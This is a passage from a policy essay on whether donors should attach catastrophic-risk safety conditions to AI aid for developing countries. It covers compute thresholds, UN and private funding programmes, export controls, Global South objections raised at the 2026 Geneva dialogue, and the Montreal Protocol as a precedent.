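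| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | The treaty forbids the training | 42 minutes | Under 4 days |
| Tolga Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model | 3 days | 1 year |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | The developer needs a licence | 29 days | 10 years |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | Development depends on safety tests | Almost 10 months | 100 years |

The lowest threshold would cover a student project on a single university server, while the highest would rarely affect a shared national cluster today. Proposals typically provide for revising the thresholds as training methods improve, and Miotti and Wasil want members to meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so. A lower threshold leaves a wider margin of safety but requires a ministry to inspect far more work that could never cause a catastrophe. Researchers disagree about whether to count computation used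 after the initial training. That decision could matter more to developing countries than the threshold itself, because most of their developers adapt existing models.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with audits of models, security and management above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would provide oversight and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Sharing resources and technology could encourage countries without frontier developers to sign, and regional institutes could help countries that lack the experts to run their own. Most of the duties would fall on large developers, so most aid recipients would have little to comply with. That seems a fair match between duty and risk, as long as the threshold stays high.

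### What the United Nations has offered

The UN has so far concentrated on widening access. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one proposed by the United States and one by China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, gives their titles as "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development" and "Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence". Resolutions of this kind are recommendations that show what governments were willing to endorse. They don't fund anything, so they create no benefit that anyone could withhold.

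*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres, discusses funding. In 2024, an expert advisory body had recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The body wanted countries to have a minimum capacity to adapt models to local needs, and hoped that a fund would encourage "common templates for interoperable governance", meaning national rules that work together. This would link money to rules much more loosely than certification does.

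Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Those in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few experts and usually no national AI strategy. To reach tier 1, they need some computing power, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models, as well as a strategy and a national AI centre. For the two lowest tiers, he suggests a small amount of local computing power supplemented by cloud computing. Governments could fund this from their own revenue, philanthropy or aid. Only countries in tier 4 train large general-purpose models, and they may not need basic support.

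Under this plan, the poorest countries would mostly get assistance that adds little catastrophic risk. A fund that supported only the lower tiers would probably not need catastrophic-risk conditions, apart from ordinary security requirements for any large cluster.

The tiers could still become conditions in another way. Under the Paris Declaration, donors are supposed to base their conditions on the recipient's own strategy. But according to the United Nations report, 59 per cent of member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. If a fund required a strategy for eligibility, governments might write one to satisfy the fund, as many did with their poverty reduction strategies. Guterres stresses that strategies should be "nationally owned", and helping governments write them before judging them would be more consistent with that aim.

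In February 2026 Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of 3 billion dollars, in remarks published by the United Nations. It would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". The sum is less than 2 per cent of what DAC members gave in aid in 2025. He assigned common safety measures to a separate process, the global dialogue on AI governance that was to open in Geneva that July. He didn't present either the fund or the safety measures as a condition of the other.

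The Global AI Fund still appears to be a proposal. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that Guterres promised to present recommendations for it soon. Until governments agree on its rules, nobody can tell whether it would attach safety conditions.

### Programmes with money behind them

Other funders have moved faster. The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa at the G20 summit in November 2025. A year later, *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that the country's export finance office was already deploying more than a tenth of the money. The office supports Emirati exporters, for example by lending to governments that buy their products and services.

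The main commercial condition for an African government is therefore that it buys from Emirati companies. A loan on these terms may not count as official aid, because the initiative is also meant to open markets. The money can still be useful, since the minister might get her cluster sooner than from a DAC donor, though she would have less choice of supplier.

The Abu Dhabi Fund for Development, which owns the export office, also plans to monitor its projects by satellite. The system can assess construction progress and flag unusual activity at a site. It could confirm that a data centre exists but not what its chips are computing, which most catastrophic-risk conditions would need to check.

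The Gates Foundation has pledged 1 billion dollars over two years for access to AI, according to *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa based on an Associated Press story. Education and health will receive about 400 million each, and farming and data in neglected languages roughly 100 million each. Bill Gates also warned of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The planned uses include adapting lessons for pupils who struggle, searching medical records for missed symptoms and advising farmers about pests. A donor can take catastrophic risk seriously and still see no need for a special condition on such tools.

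AI companies are contributing too, although the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, acknowledged that the announced sums are small compared with what technology companies spend on commercial products. OpenAI and the foundation have jointly committed $50 million to train health workers in Rwandan clinics, and Suzman expects the pilot to expand to other African countries soon. Anthropic is working with the foundation on vaccine development and on data about local crops. The partners have presented these as specific projects that include no general claim on the companies' profits and no say in how they develop frontier models.

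Multilateral lenders are at an earlier stage. In October, Whitehead (2026) reported in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme would start their joint AI initiative in five countries. The agreements with those governments will be an early indication of what a development bank asks for when it finances AI on a large scale.

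Governments of countries with frontier AI companies have strategic reasons to be generous. Dennis and colleagues mention the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, through which the United States pledged 100 million dollars in 2024 for skills and access in developing countries. China has made "shared benefits", including support for AI infrastructure, a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative. Either country might expect diplomatic support in return without making it a written condition.

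None of these programmes has a reported condition that explicitly addresses catastrophic risk. Their known terms concern who supplies the equipment and what the money is for. However, these are only a handful of programmes, and press reports rarely reproduce loan agreements. Other bilateral programmes or unpublished contracts could contain such a condition, so the evidence shows only that catastrophic-risk conditions are not a visible part of AI aid.

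### Terms that come with the technology

An aid recipient can be bound by a safety rule that no donor wrote. When an aid programme pays for a hosted model, its users normally have to accept usage policies that the provider writes and enforces. A clinic in Rwanda that uses such a model is probably subject to a ban on weapons development that it has never discussed with a donor.

This kind of rule has two advantages. It doesn't single out poor countries, since it also applies to users in California, and it restricts only the use of the model. But the ministry can't negotiate it, and the provider can change it without consulting anyone. If the provider wrongly suspends a hospital's account, the hospital may have to appeal to that same provider.

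Providers also choose which countries to serve. Dennis and colleagues record that in January 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were all unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Anthropic also excluded Libya, Myanmar and Venezuela. These lists seem to reflect sanctions and political rivalry more than any assessment of how safely people there would use a model.

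Export controls set the strictest terms on hardware. These laws require a seller to get its government's permission before shipping certain goods abroad. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and Japan and the Netherlands help enforce the controls. A seller or buyer who breaches the controls commits an offence, so the penalty applies whether or not an aid agency is willing to stop paying.

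In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have gone further by setting conditions on exports of advanced models' weights, adding new security conditions, and limiting chips for certain countries. A requirement to protect weights from theft could reduce catastrophic risk as well as protect an American lead over China, so it could count as a safety condition even if the administration had mixed motives. But the rule would have applied to commercial exports, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

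The World Internet Conference report treats such controls as a zero-sum pursuit of advantage that hasn't stopped AI from spreading. Its criticism is unsurprising, since its writing group came from Chinese institutions and China is the main target of the American controls. Still, a developing country buying chips can't easily tell whether a security term exists to stop a catastrophe or to keep the chips away from China, because the physical precautions may be identical. Other clauses would reveal the purpose, such as a ban on using Chinese equipment elsewhere in the same building when it poses no threat to the cluster's security.

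In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. Companies that propose a package must include measures to secure the models and must comply with export controls. Federal loans and guarantees can support the sales, which makes the programme resemble the Emirati one. A government that accepts a package buys it with a subsidised loan, and the security measures are part of the purchase. A government that objects to them can't appeal to the Paris Declaration, because the Declaration's promises cover aid, not sales.

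## Objections from developing countries, and the replies

No known AI aid programme appears to include a condition on catastrophic risk, so developing countries have had little occasion to object to one. Their ministers and diplomats have mostly criticised the wider international effort to define and measure AI safety, in which a few governments and companies do most of the work. Someone could hold either objection without the other. A minister who wants a computing cluster might support a global agreement on dangerous AI but refuse to sign it as a condition of receiving the hardware. Or she might think the global agenda misguided but readily agree to have the cluster guarded.

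### What governments said in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the UN press release reproduced in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The ranking groups all governments together, and building capacity can include learning to test a model, so the result doesn't show that poor countries care less about safety.

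The session on safety covers the diplomats' complaints most fully. The United Nations' transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*, comes from speech-recognition software and is not an official record, so its exact wording is uncertain. Pakistan's delegate called safe AI a shared interest of all nations, but asked who defines safety and in whose interest. The delegate argued that a small number of states and firms set the benchmarks, and that unless developing countries take part, the standards will be "exported rather than shared". Bangladesh's delegate objected to standards that a few countries develop and many have to apply. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the session, said that whoever owns the computing power has more influence over which risks people measure, and in which languages.

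Liz Orembo, who works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, gives a similar account of the session in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). The transcript supports her account of the Pakistani and Costa Rican speeches. She also writes that South Africa demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. This demand does not appear in the transcript, though a sentence seems to be missing just before the South African delegate's warning that governance could reinforce existing inequalities. The rest of the speech was milder than her summary suggests. The delegate credited existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, with establishing a shared baseline, and worried that countries pursuing digital sovereignty might end up with incompatible rules.

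Nobody in the session objected to conditions on aid as such, so applying the speakers' arguments to the minister's list requires some inference. A few of the arguments are weaker when applied this way.

### Paternalism

Suppose a health minister in a country with very few doctors wants to use a diagnostic model that makes more mistakes in the local language than in English. She decides that an imperfect model is better than no diagnosis. If a donor from a country with plenty of doctors blocks the project to protect patients, the donor is deciding what risks those patients should take. The minister knows more about the alternatives, and her government will have to answer for the result.

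The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, made a general version of this argument in Geneva. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for rules that leave each country room to test approaches suited to local conditions. Brazil's delegate likewise defended states' right to adopt their own regulations according to national priorities.

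Donors have a good reply to the charge of paternalism when a safety condition protects people in other countries. A minister in the recipient country can't accept a risk on their behalf, so the condition isn't paternalistic in the strict sense, even if she dislikes it.

This answer is correct, but a condition can avoid paternalism without being fair. A tariff that protects the donor's chip-makers isn't paternalistic either, and that doesn't make it fair. The minister may also agree that she has no right to endanger outsiders, but doubt that her cluster endangers anyone. If the donor still insists, it is overruling her judgement of the facts. That isn't paternalism, but it will feel very much like it, and she can fairly ask to see the evidence.

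Donors also invite the charge when they present every precaution as a favour to the recipient. If they want a model's weights guarded because a thief could use them against a third country, it is more honest to give that reason.

### Gatekeeping and the ladder

The suspicion that rich countries use rules to stay ahead is much older than AI. Its best-known modern statement is *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), by the economist Ha-Joon Chang. He took the title from Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist who accused Britain of using tariffs to become an industrial power and then recommending free trade to everyone else. Chang argued that most of today's rich countries had done the same. Britain and the United States heavily protected their young industries while catching up, and several European countries had weak patent laws that let their firms copy foreign inventions. Rich countries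 later used trade agreements and the conditions on structural adjustment loans to press poor ones to give up the same tools.

Critics can make the same argument about AI. Companies in the leading countries trained their models on data from all over the world and bought as many chips as they could afford, when hardly any binding safety rules applied to them. Now that other countries want to follow, the leaders warn that the technology is dangerous. On this view, a security audit or a limit on training makes it harder for those countries to catch up, whatever its proponents believe about their own motives.

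Two civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, go further. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) argued on 3 July that AI has consolidated "neocolonial structures of development" and that the emerging order "lacks legitimacy". They said a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, while communities in the South supply cheap labour, minerals, land and energy. They want governments to invest in public computing power. They object to corporate power, not safety rules, but someone who accepts their analysis will expect a donor's safety condition to serve the same corporations.

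That expectation has precedents. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to global health, where developing countries give researchers access to their genetic resources but usually don't get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products. They even question the word "sharing", since it may describe a relationship of dependency.

The economist Douglas Irwin objected that Chang had looked only at countries that succeeded, without checking whether countries that failed had used the same policies. But even if Chang is wrong about growth, the gatekeeping charge holds as long as rich countries demand of others what they didn't do themselves, and that part of his history is fairly secure.

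The comparison is weaker on harm. When a poor country raises a tariff, the damage abroad is usually limited to some lost sales. If someone steals a closed frontier model from a badly guarded building, people in other countries may die. A rule can also be right even if the countries proposing it prospered without it. Rich countries industrialised on coal, which gives them a larger duty to pay for cleaner energy but doesn't make burning coal less harmful. Their history is better evidence about who should pay for safety than about whether safety is needed.

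Open-weight models also complicate the charge of gatekeeping, because a donor can't restrict access when anyone can download a comparable model. This is partly why critics of gatekeeping favour open models. The South Centre wants governments to promote open-source AI so that countries avoid dependence on one supplier, and Pakistan's Ministry of IT and Telecommunication (2026) reported that its minister asked in Geneva for investment in open-source models and shared computing. A donor can agree to all of this at little risk, except for the most capable models.

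A donor can't easily prove that its motives are pure, and they probably aren't. A foreign ministry may want to prevent a catastrophe and also be pleased that the precautions help its own companies. It is more useful to ask whether the condition would still make sense if the donor had nothing to sell.

### A double standard

In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13, according to figures Bogantes Zamora gave in Geneva. The two countries therefore produced about 88 per cent of the total, and they hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. A developing country can reasonably ask why safety inspectors would start with its 1,000 chips. On the estimates used earlier, xAI used about forty times as much computation to train Grok 4 as those chips could perform in a year.

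American domestic rules make the complaint stronger. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order that President Trump signed in June. Under it, developers of the most capable models may choose to give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly disclaims any compulsory licence or approval. If an American agency required the minister's parliament to pass a licensing law, it would be demanding something its own president had just ruled out for the companies that build the frontier models.

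A European donor would be in a better position, since the AI Act is binding. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. A government that had just delayed its own obligations would have to explain why a poor country couldn't have the same delay.

The joint civil society statement calls for a principle from climate negotiations, "common but differentiated responsibilities". All countries share a duty under this principle, but those that did more to cause the problem and are better able to solve it have to do more. Applied to AI, it would place most of the duties on frontier developers and the governments that host them. Canada's ambassador to the UN, David Lametti, appeared to accept part of this when he said at the General Assembly that developers should be responsible when things go wrong, according to the Rwandan news outlet KT Press.

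One reply is that hypocrisy doesn't make a rule wrong. A stolen model is equally dangerous whether or not the donor's own laws are lax, so Washington's lack of a licensing law is a poor reason for a minister to refuse to lock the building. Still, the inconsistency matters for two practical reasons. It is evidence about the donor's motive, since a government that truly feared a catastrophe would presumably start with the largest source of risk. It also makes recipient governments less willing to comply, and unwilling governments tend to comply only on paper.

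A donor could give a better reply by comparing similar sites. Few people would expect a university cluster in Accra and a frontier laboratory in California to meet the same standard. The fair comparison is with a cluster of the same size in the donor country, or with another site that stores the same closed weights. If the developer already protects those weights with strict access controls at home, asking for the same controls abroad is equal treatment. The charge of unequal treatment is therefore strongest against conditions on national policy and weakest against security rules for particular goods.

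### The wrong risks

Orembo separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help with a biological attack, while deployment risks come from how institutions use it. Her examples of deployment risks include credit-scoring systems that exclude informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens can't meaningfully refuse, and automated welfare decisions with no appeal. A model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in such settings because the tests don't cover the institutions around it.

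Her most striking example comes from the preliminary report that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented in Geneva. The panel found that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides and confused categories of disease. Such errors can be as deadly as more exotic accidents, but developers rarely notice them because frontier evaluations seldom include the languages concerned.

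Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, made a related point in the Geneva session. He said that people instinctively think of catastrophic risk when they hear the word "safe", but that the most widespread harm is already here, as people can no longer tell what is real. The dialogue's final summary is closer to his concern about present harms than to the concerns of frontier researchers. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of convergence, including human rights and the protection of children, none of which mentions catastrophic risk.

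Orembo calls fears of catastrophic risk from frontier models legitimate and deserving of serious attention. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of the evidence by a large group of experts, told the same Geneva session that nobody could still dismiss these risks as speculative. If both are right, the two sets of risks compete only for money, staff and attention.

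In a small ministry, competition for skilled staff can be severe. Suppose the minister has four engineers who understand the cluster. If the donor's condition requires two of them to handle logs of computing jobs, those two can't check the translation system in the clinics. Her patients would face a likely harm from mistranslated prescriptions so that other people, mostly abroad, might be protected from an unlikely one.

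The objection supports paying for the extra engineers and funding tests of ordinary systems without attaching conditions. It doesn't justify adding clinics, credit scoring and welfare appeals to the donor's list of conditions. Long lists have a poor record, and most of these harms fall on the recipient's own citizens, so conditions covering them would bring back the problem of paternalism.

Orembo's second argument applies more directly to aid. She points out that many safety rules assume working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, reliable electricity, and journalists who can expose failures. Without these, requiring a company to publish a report on its system may change nothing, because the company may face no consequences for what the report reveals. A donor that copies a disclosure rule from its own law could therefore get full compliance and no extra safety. Physical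 security measures such as locked doors are less vulnerable to this problem, although someone still has to check that they are in use.

Counting incidents won't settle which risks matter more. Catastrophes are rare, so records of past harm will nearly always show more faulty translations. The records are also patchy. The UAE's science adviser told the Geneva session that incident monitors track failures voluntarily and separately, with no legal duty to report and no guaranteed way for lessons to reach regulators abroad. More evidence may come from the first independent report on AI safety risks across the Global Majority. Participants reviewed its early findings at a meeting the day after the dialogue, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

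### Exclusion from writing the rules

Governments in Geneva complained most about exclusion. According to the UN's press release, the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in designing the rules. The scientific panel found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. Indian minister Kirti Vardhan Singh told the dialogue that developing countries need more capacity before they can share in global decisions, according to NDTV's *India Calls for Human-Centric, Inclusive AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue*.

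Sometimes the barrier is as ordinary as a visa. A speaker from the Center for Responsible AI, an Indian research centre, was standing in for a colleague, Geetha Raju, who could not get one at short notice.

The South Centre argues that talks on AI governance will be legitimate only if the Global South can participate substantively and has an equal voice. Few existing institutions would meet this standard. The World Bank and the IMF would not, because richer members have more votes.

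One answer is that the Geneva dialogue has already begun to solve the problem by giving "every country a seat at the table", as UN Secretary-General António Guterres put it in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). But countries don't yet decide much there. The dialogue produced a summary by its two co-chairs, and Tanner and colleagues note that it currently has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

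Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, thinks a seat is not enough. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he described AI companies discussing standards in one room and rival governments negotiating in another, while everyone else waits outside, even though they will depend on AI systems and suffer when those systems fail. He said most states can't assess a frontier model today and won't be able to for years, so "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial". He offered Rwanda's National AI Agency as a regional host for shared testing, where experts would help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced systems themselves.

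Nsengiyumva also responded to that month's calls to slow, or "pace", frontier AI development. He called this the right instinct, but objected that the rest of the world had never agreed to let a few firms and governments choose the speed. He apparently agrees with the aim and objects to the procedure, so it would be a mistake to read him as opposing safety rules or as accepting whatever the companies decide.

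Defenders of expert-led rules could reply that technical findings don't depend on who makes them. If a team in London discovers that a model helps people make a pathogen, that is also true in Kigali. This is a fair point about findings, but rules also require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, where to set a threshold and who pays for the precautions. A scientist in London has no special authority on these questions. The findings may also be incomplete because the team in London chose what to test, as the mistranslated antibiotics suggest.

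A stronger defence appeals to urgency. If a dangerous model already exists, it could cause harm before every government has built a testing institute. That may justify acting before then on the few assets that could do irreversible harm, such as closed model weights, but it can hardly justify a permanent rule that recipients had no part in writing.

In principle, exclusion is somewhat less serious for an aid condition than for a global standard, because the recipient is a party to the agreement and can ask for changes. But a country that badly needs the money may not dare to ask. It may also have no one who can judge the donor's risk assessment. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research studio, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides, according to eTrade for all. Without that capacity, the minister could win every procedural right the South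 Centre asks for and still have to rely on the donor's judgment of the danger.

### Evidence for and against each charge

For a particular condition, the minister wouldn't have to rely on general suspicion. She could look for the following:

| Charge | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | The donor can't name anyone outside the country whom the condition protects | The donor leaves purely domestic risks to the recipient |
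| Gatekeeping | Customers of the donor's own companies get an exemption | Equipment from any supplier can meet the requirement |
| Double standard | A university in the donor country may run a similar cluster without the controls | The donor already enforces the same controls at home |
| Wrong risks | Staff leave more urgent safety work to meet the condition | The donor pays for extra staff, and local tests show a serious danger to outsiders |
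| Exclusion | The donor presents a finished text and withholds its risk assessment | Recipients' comments changed the draft, and they can check the evidence |

A condition could pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a rule on guarding closed weights might protect outsiders, favour no supplier and match the donor's practice at home, but the donor might still present it to the minister as a finished text. She would then have good reason to object to how the donor made the rule, but much less reason to object to its content.

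### Whether safety work serves development

Some researchers reject the premise of this dispute because they think safety benefits developing countries anyway. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that safety is a condition for lasting innovation. As an example of the harm from neglecting it, they cite a 2022 ransomware attack in which criminals locked the computer systems of more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and demanded payment. The government declared a national emergency in response, and the attack cost the economy around 2.4 per cent of annual output. More capable AI could make such attacks more frequent and severe.

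They also argue that safety builds trust, and that people adopt technology they trust. Their example is M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service. They say its institutional backing and strong security reassured users and made widespread adoption possible. They cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, as a warning. They contrast it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach of building safety into the training and infrastructure that go with a transfer of nuclear technology.

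In the conference paper *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) make the same case. They advise researchers in these countries to work on local problems, such as the safety of models in local languages and the effects of AI on informal work, rather than copy existing institutes' work. They also suggest that safety investments could, in extreme scenarios, lead to perhaps exponential growth, which is a very large claim to base on examples like these.

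The Costa Rican case is persuasive for ordinary cybersecurity, since the country that neglects it suffers most of the loss. M-PESA is a weaker example. Its customers cared whether their own money was safe and would have left a service that lost it. A clinic's patients have no similar way of noticing whether the cluster keeps records of large computing jobs, so those records won't win their trust. The development argument is strongest for precautions that protect the recipient, but the case for a catastrophic-risk condition depends on protecting everyone else.

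The argument that safety work benefits the recipient does little to justify making other help conditional on that work. A government that agrees needs money and training more than it needs a condition. If the government disagrees, a donor who insists on the work for the country's own good is being paternalistic. The argument is still a good reason to fund safety work, and to expect better compliance where the benefits are local.

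At an AI safety meeting in Delhi in February 2026, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank argued that developing countries need help early, so that they can build safety into their systems before large-scale use, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He also described exercises with large technology companies in which countries could learn to defend themselves against attacks.

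### Disagreement within the Global South

Developing countries don't share a position on these questions. In the Geneva session, Bangladesh's delegate asked for a framework with binding legal obligations. Brazil's delegate put more weight on the freedom to regulate differently, and the UAE's adviser warned that a single standard might settle at the lowest common denominator. Bogantes Zamora opposed uniform rules, but said that national context must not become an excuse for systems that can't compare evidence or recognise one another's safeguards. Before the next dialogue, she wants countries to agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports.

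Singapore, which is small but rich, has largely accepted that it won't write the main rules. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told the Delhi meeting that Singaporeans rely on technology that comes from elsewhere, but that small states still have agency. She compared AI with aviation. When Singapore expanded its airport, it needed research, tests and simulations to decide how far behind an A380's powerful engine blast other aircraft should take off. Airlines would struggle if every country chose a different distance, so Teo also wants standards that work across borders. Her approach is for small countries to gain influence by doing good technical work that others can use.

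Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, is more worried about enforcement. According to Digital Watch's summary, he warned that standards have no impact without an agency able to apply them. Malaysia helped to set up a regional AI safety network in 2025, when it chaired ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, and he wants lasting institutions behind the network. His argument is close to a recipient's own case against compliance that exists only on paper, and he might be receptive to a donor who offered to pay for an enforcement agency.

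Kenya has joined the international network of AI safety institutes, and its communications regulator has set up a scheme to supervise new AI applications. Orembo welcomes both steps but thinks Kenya still lacks the skills to evaluate imported frontier models. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, said at the General Assembly that Africa must do more than consume AI built elsewhere. He wants African countries to have enough technical and institutional capacity to make meaningful choices about what they use, though he didn't ask for every country to build a frontier model.

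Alliances divide the countries further. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Meanwhile, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Costa Rica did so less than two weeks before its minister warned in Geneva about the concentration of computing power. A small country may well want to join the strongest supplier and still complain about its strength. Donors should be careful about treating any one government's speech as the view of the South.

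Governments and civil society also want different things. Officials who defend their freedom to regulate are asking outsiders to interfere less. But several of the harms Orembo describes come from systems that governments run, such as compulsory digital identity and automated welfare, so a donor who turned her list of risks into conditions would have to interfere a good deal more.

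## Four earlier cases of international safety rules for developing countries

Developing countries have been subject to international safety rules for decades, and they have received some far better than others. Their governments still praise the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Many of them resent the Financial Action Task Force's public lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. World Bank safeguards and the rules on nuclear trade have had a more mixed reception. For each case, this section asks who wrote the rules, whether rich countries had to follow them, who paid, who judged compliance, what the penalties were for breaking them, and what the rules achieved.

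### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Rich countries had made and used most of them, but China and India were about to build refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people, which could have cancelled out the cuts elsewhere. Both countries stayed out of the treaty at first. They joined after the parties agreed in London in 1990 to create a Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for compliance.

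Rich countries had to act first and ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, while developing countries with low consumption had until 2010. Everyone had the same final target, so poorer countries got more time but no permanent exemption. The parties can also tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and Taiwan's National Development Council explains that such a change takes effect without a new round of ratification. If it comes to a vote, the change needs a majority of developing countries and a majority of rich ones, so neither group can impose it on the other.

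The fund pays the agreed incremental cost, which is the extra expense a country bears because it complies. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to replace its equipment anyway. Machines that use CFCs would cost 1 million dollars, and machines that don't would cost 1.4 million. The fund would pay the 400,000 dollar difference and the factory would pay the rest. Real cases are harder to calculate because, for example, the new machines may also save electricity. The parties keep a list of the kinds of cost that qualify. The Multilateral Fund says it also finances national ozone offices and training for technicians and customs officers.

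Donors and recipients run the fund together. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, the committee in charge has seven members from each group, and the groups take turns at the chair. Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, the Ozone Secretariat's rules of procedure require a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. If all 14 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group, so seven donors and three recipients could not pass it. In *Decision XXXVII/19* (2025), the parties endorsed a committee on which Cuba, Lesotho, Japan and the United States each have one vote.

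Several agencies, including the World Bank, carry out the projects. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Multilateral Fund* let these agencies apply only considerations relevant to running effective and economical projects. In effect, the Bank can't ask a government to cut tariffs in exchange for a CFC-free factory.

A small committee of the parties reviews each country's figures and proposes decisions to the full meeting. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that the meeting adopted all nine of the committee's proposed decisions in November 2025. When a country breaches the rules, the parties usually respond first with help and a timetable for returning to compliance, and then with warnings. In serious cases they can suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its access to money. The parties also agreed to restrict trade in the listed chemicals with countries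 outside the treaty, so countries faced pressure to join as well as a reward for joining.

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), and the ozone layer is recovering. Vietnam, which joined the Montreal Protocol in 1994, has stopped consuming CFCs and two other groups of chemicals, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

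This record is more believable than most because scientists can check countries' reports by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC were rising, although countries claimed to have almost stopped making it. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

Countries have since used the treaty to address a harder problem, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that many manufacturers adopted in place of CFCs. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries are to cut HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2047. By late 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. Measured emissions of one HFC, HFC-23, are well above what governments report,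 and nobody has fully explained the gap.

The fund's weak point is money. The parties provided a record 965 million dollars for 2024–2026. For 2027–2029, the treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between 1.23 and 1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on 695 million, which is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate. Only 360 million of that is new, and the rest is carried over from the previous period. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, the United States had argued in 2025 that the previous amount was too high and that the committee would probably approve little more than half of it. The large carry-over gives that argument some support. Still, recipients have an equal vote only on how the fund is spent, and they can't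 make donors contribute more.

Developing countries that complain about the treaty mostly want it to do more. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reported that the African Group proposed stronger licensing and customs training at the November meeting to stop illegal trade in refrigerants. Governments that resented the rules would be unlikely to ask for better enforcement. Iran's environment department called the treaty a model of cooperation, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026), although Iran hasn't ratified the Kigali Amendment and blames American and Israeli attacks for the delay. In KT Press' *Rwanda PM* (2026), Rwanda's prime minister, Nsengiyumva, was more demanding, calling for developing countries to have the skills and money to shape the change themselves instead of adapting to technology from elsewhere.

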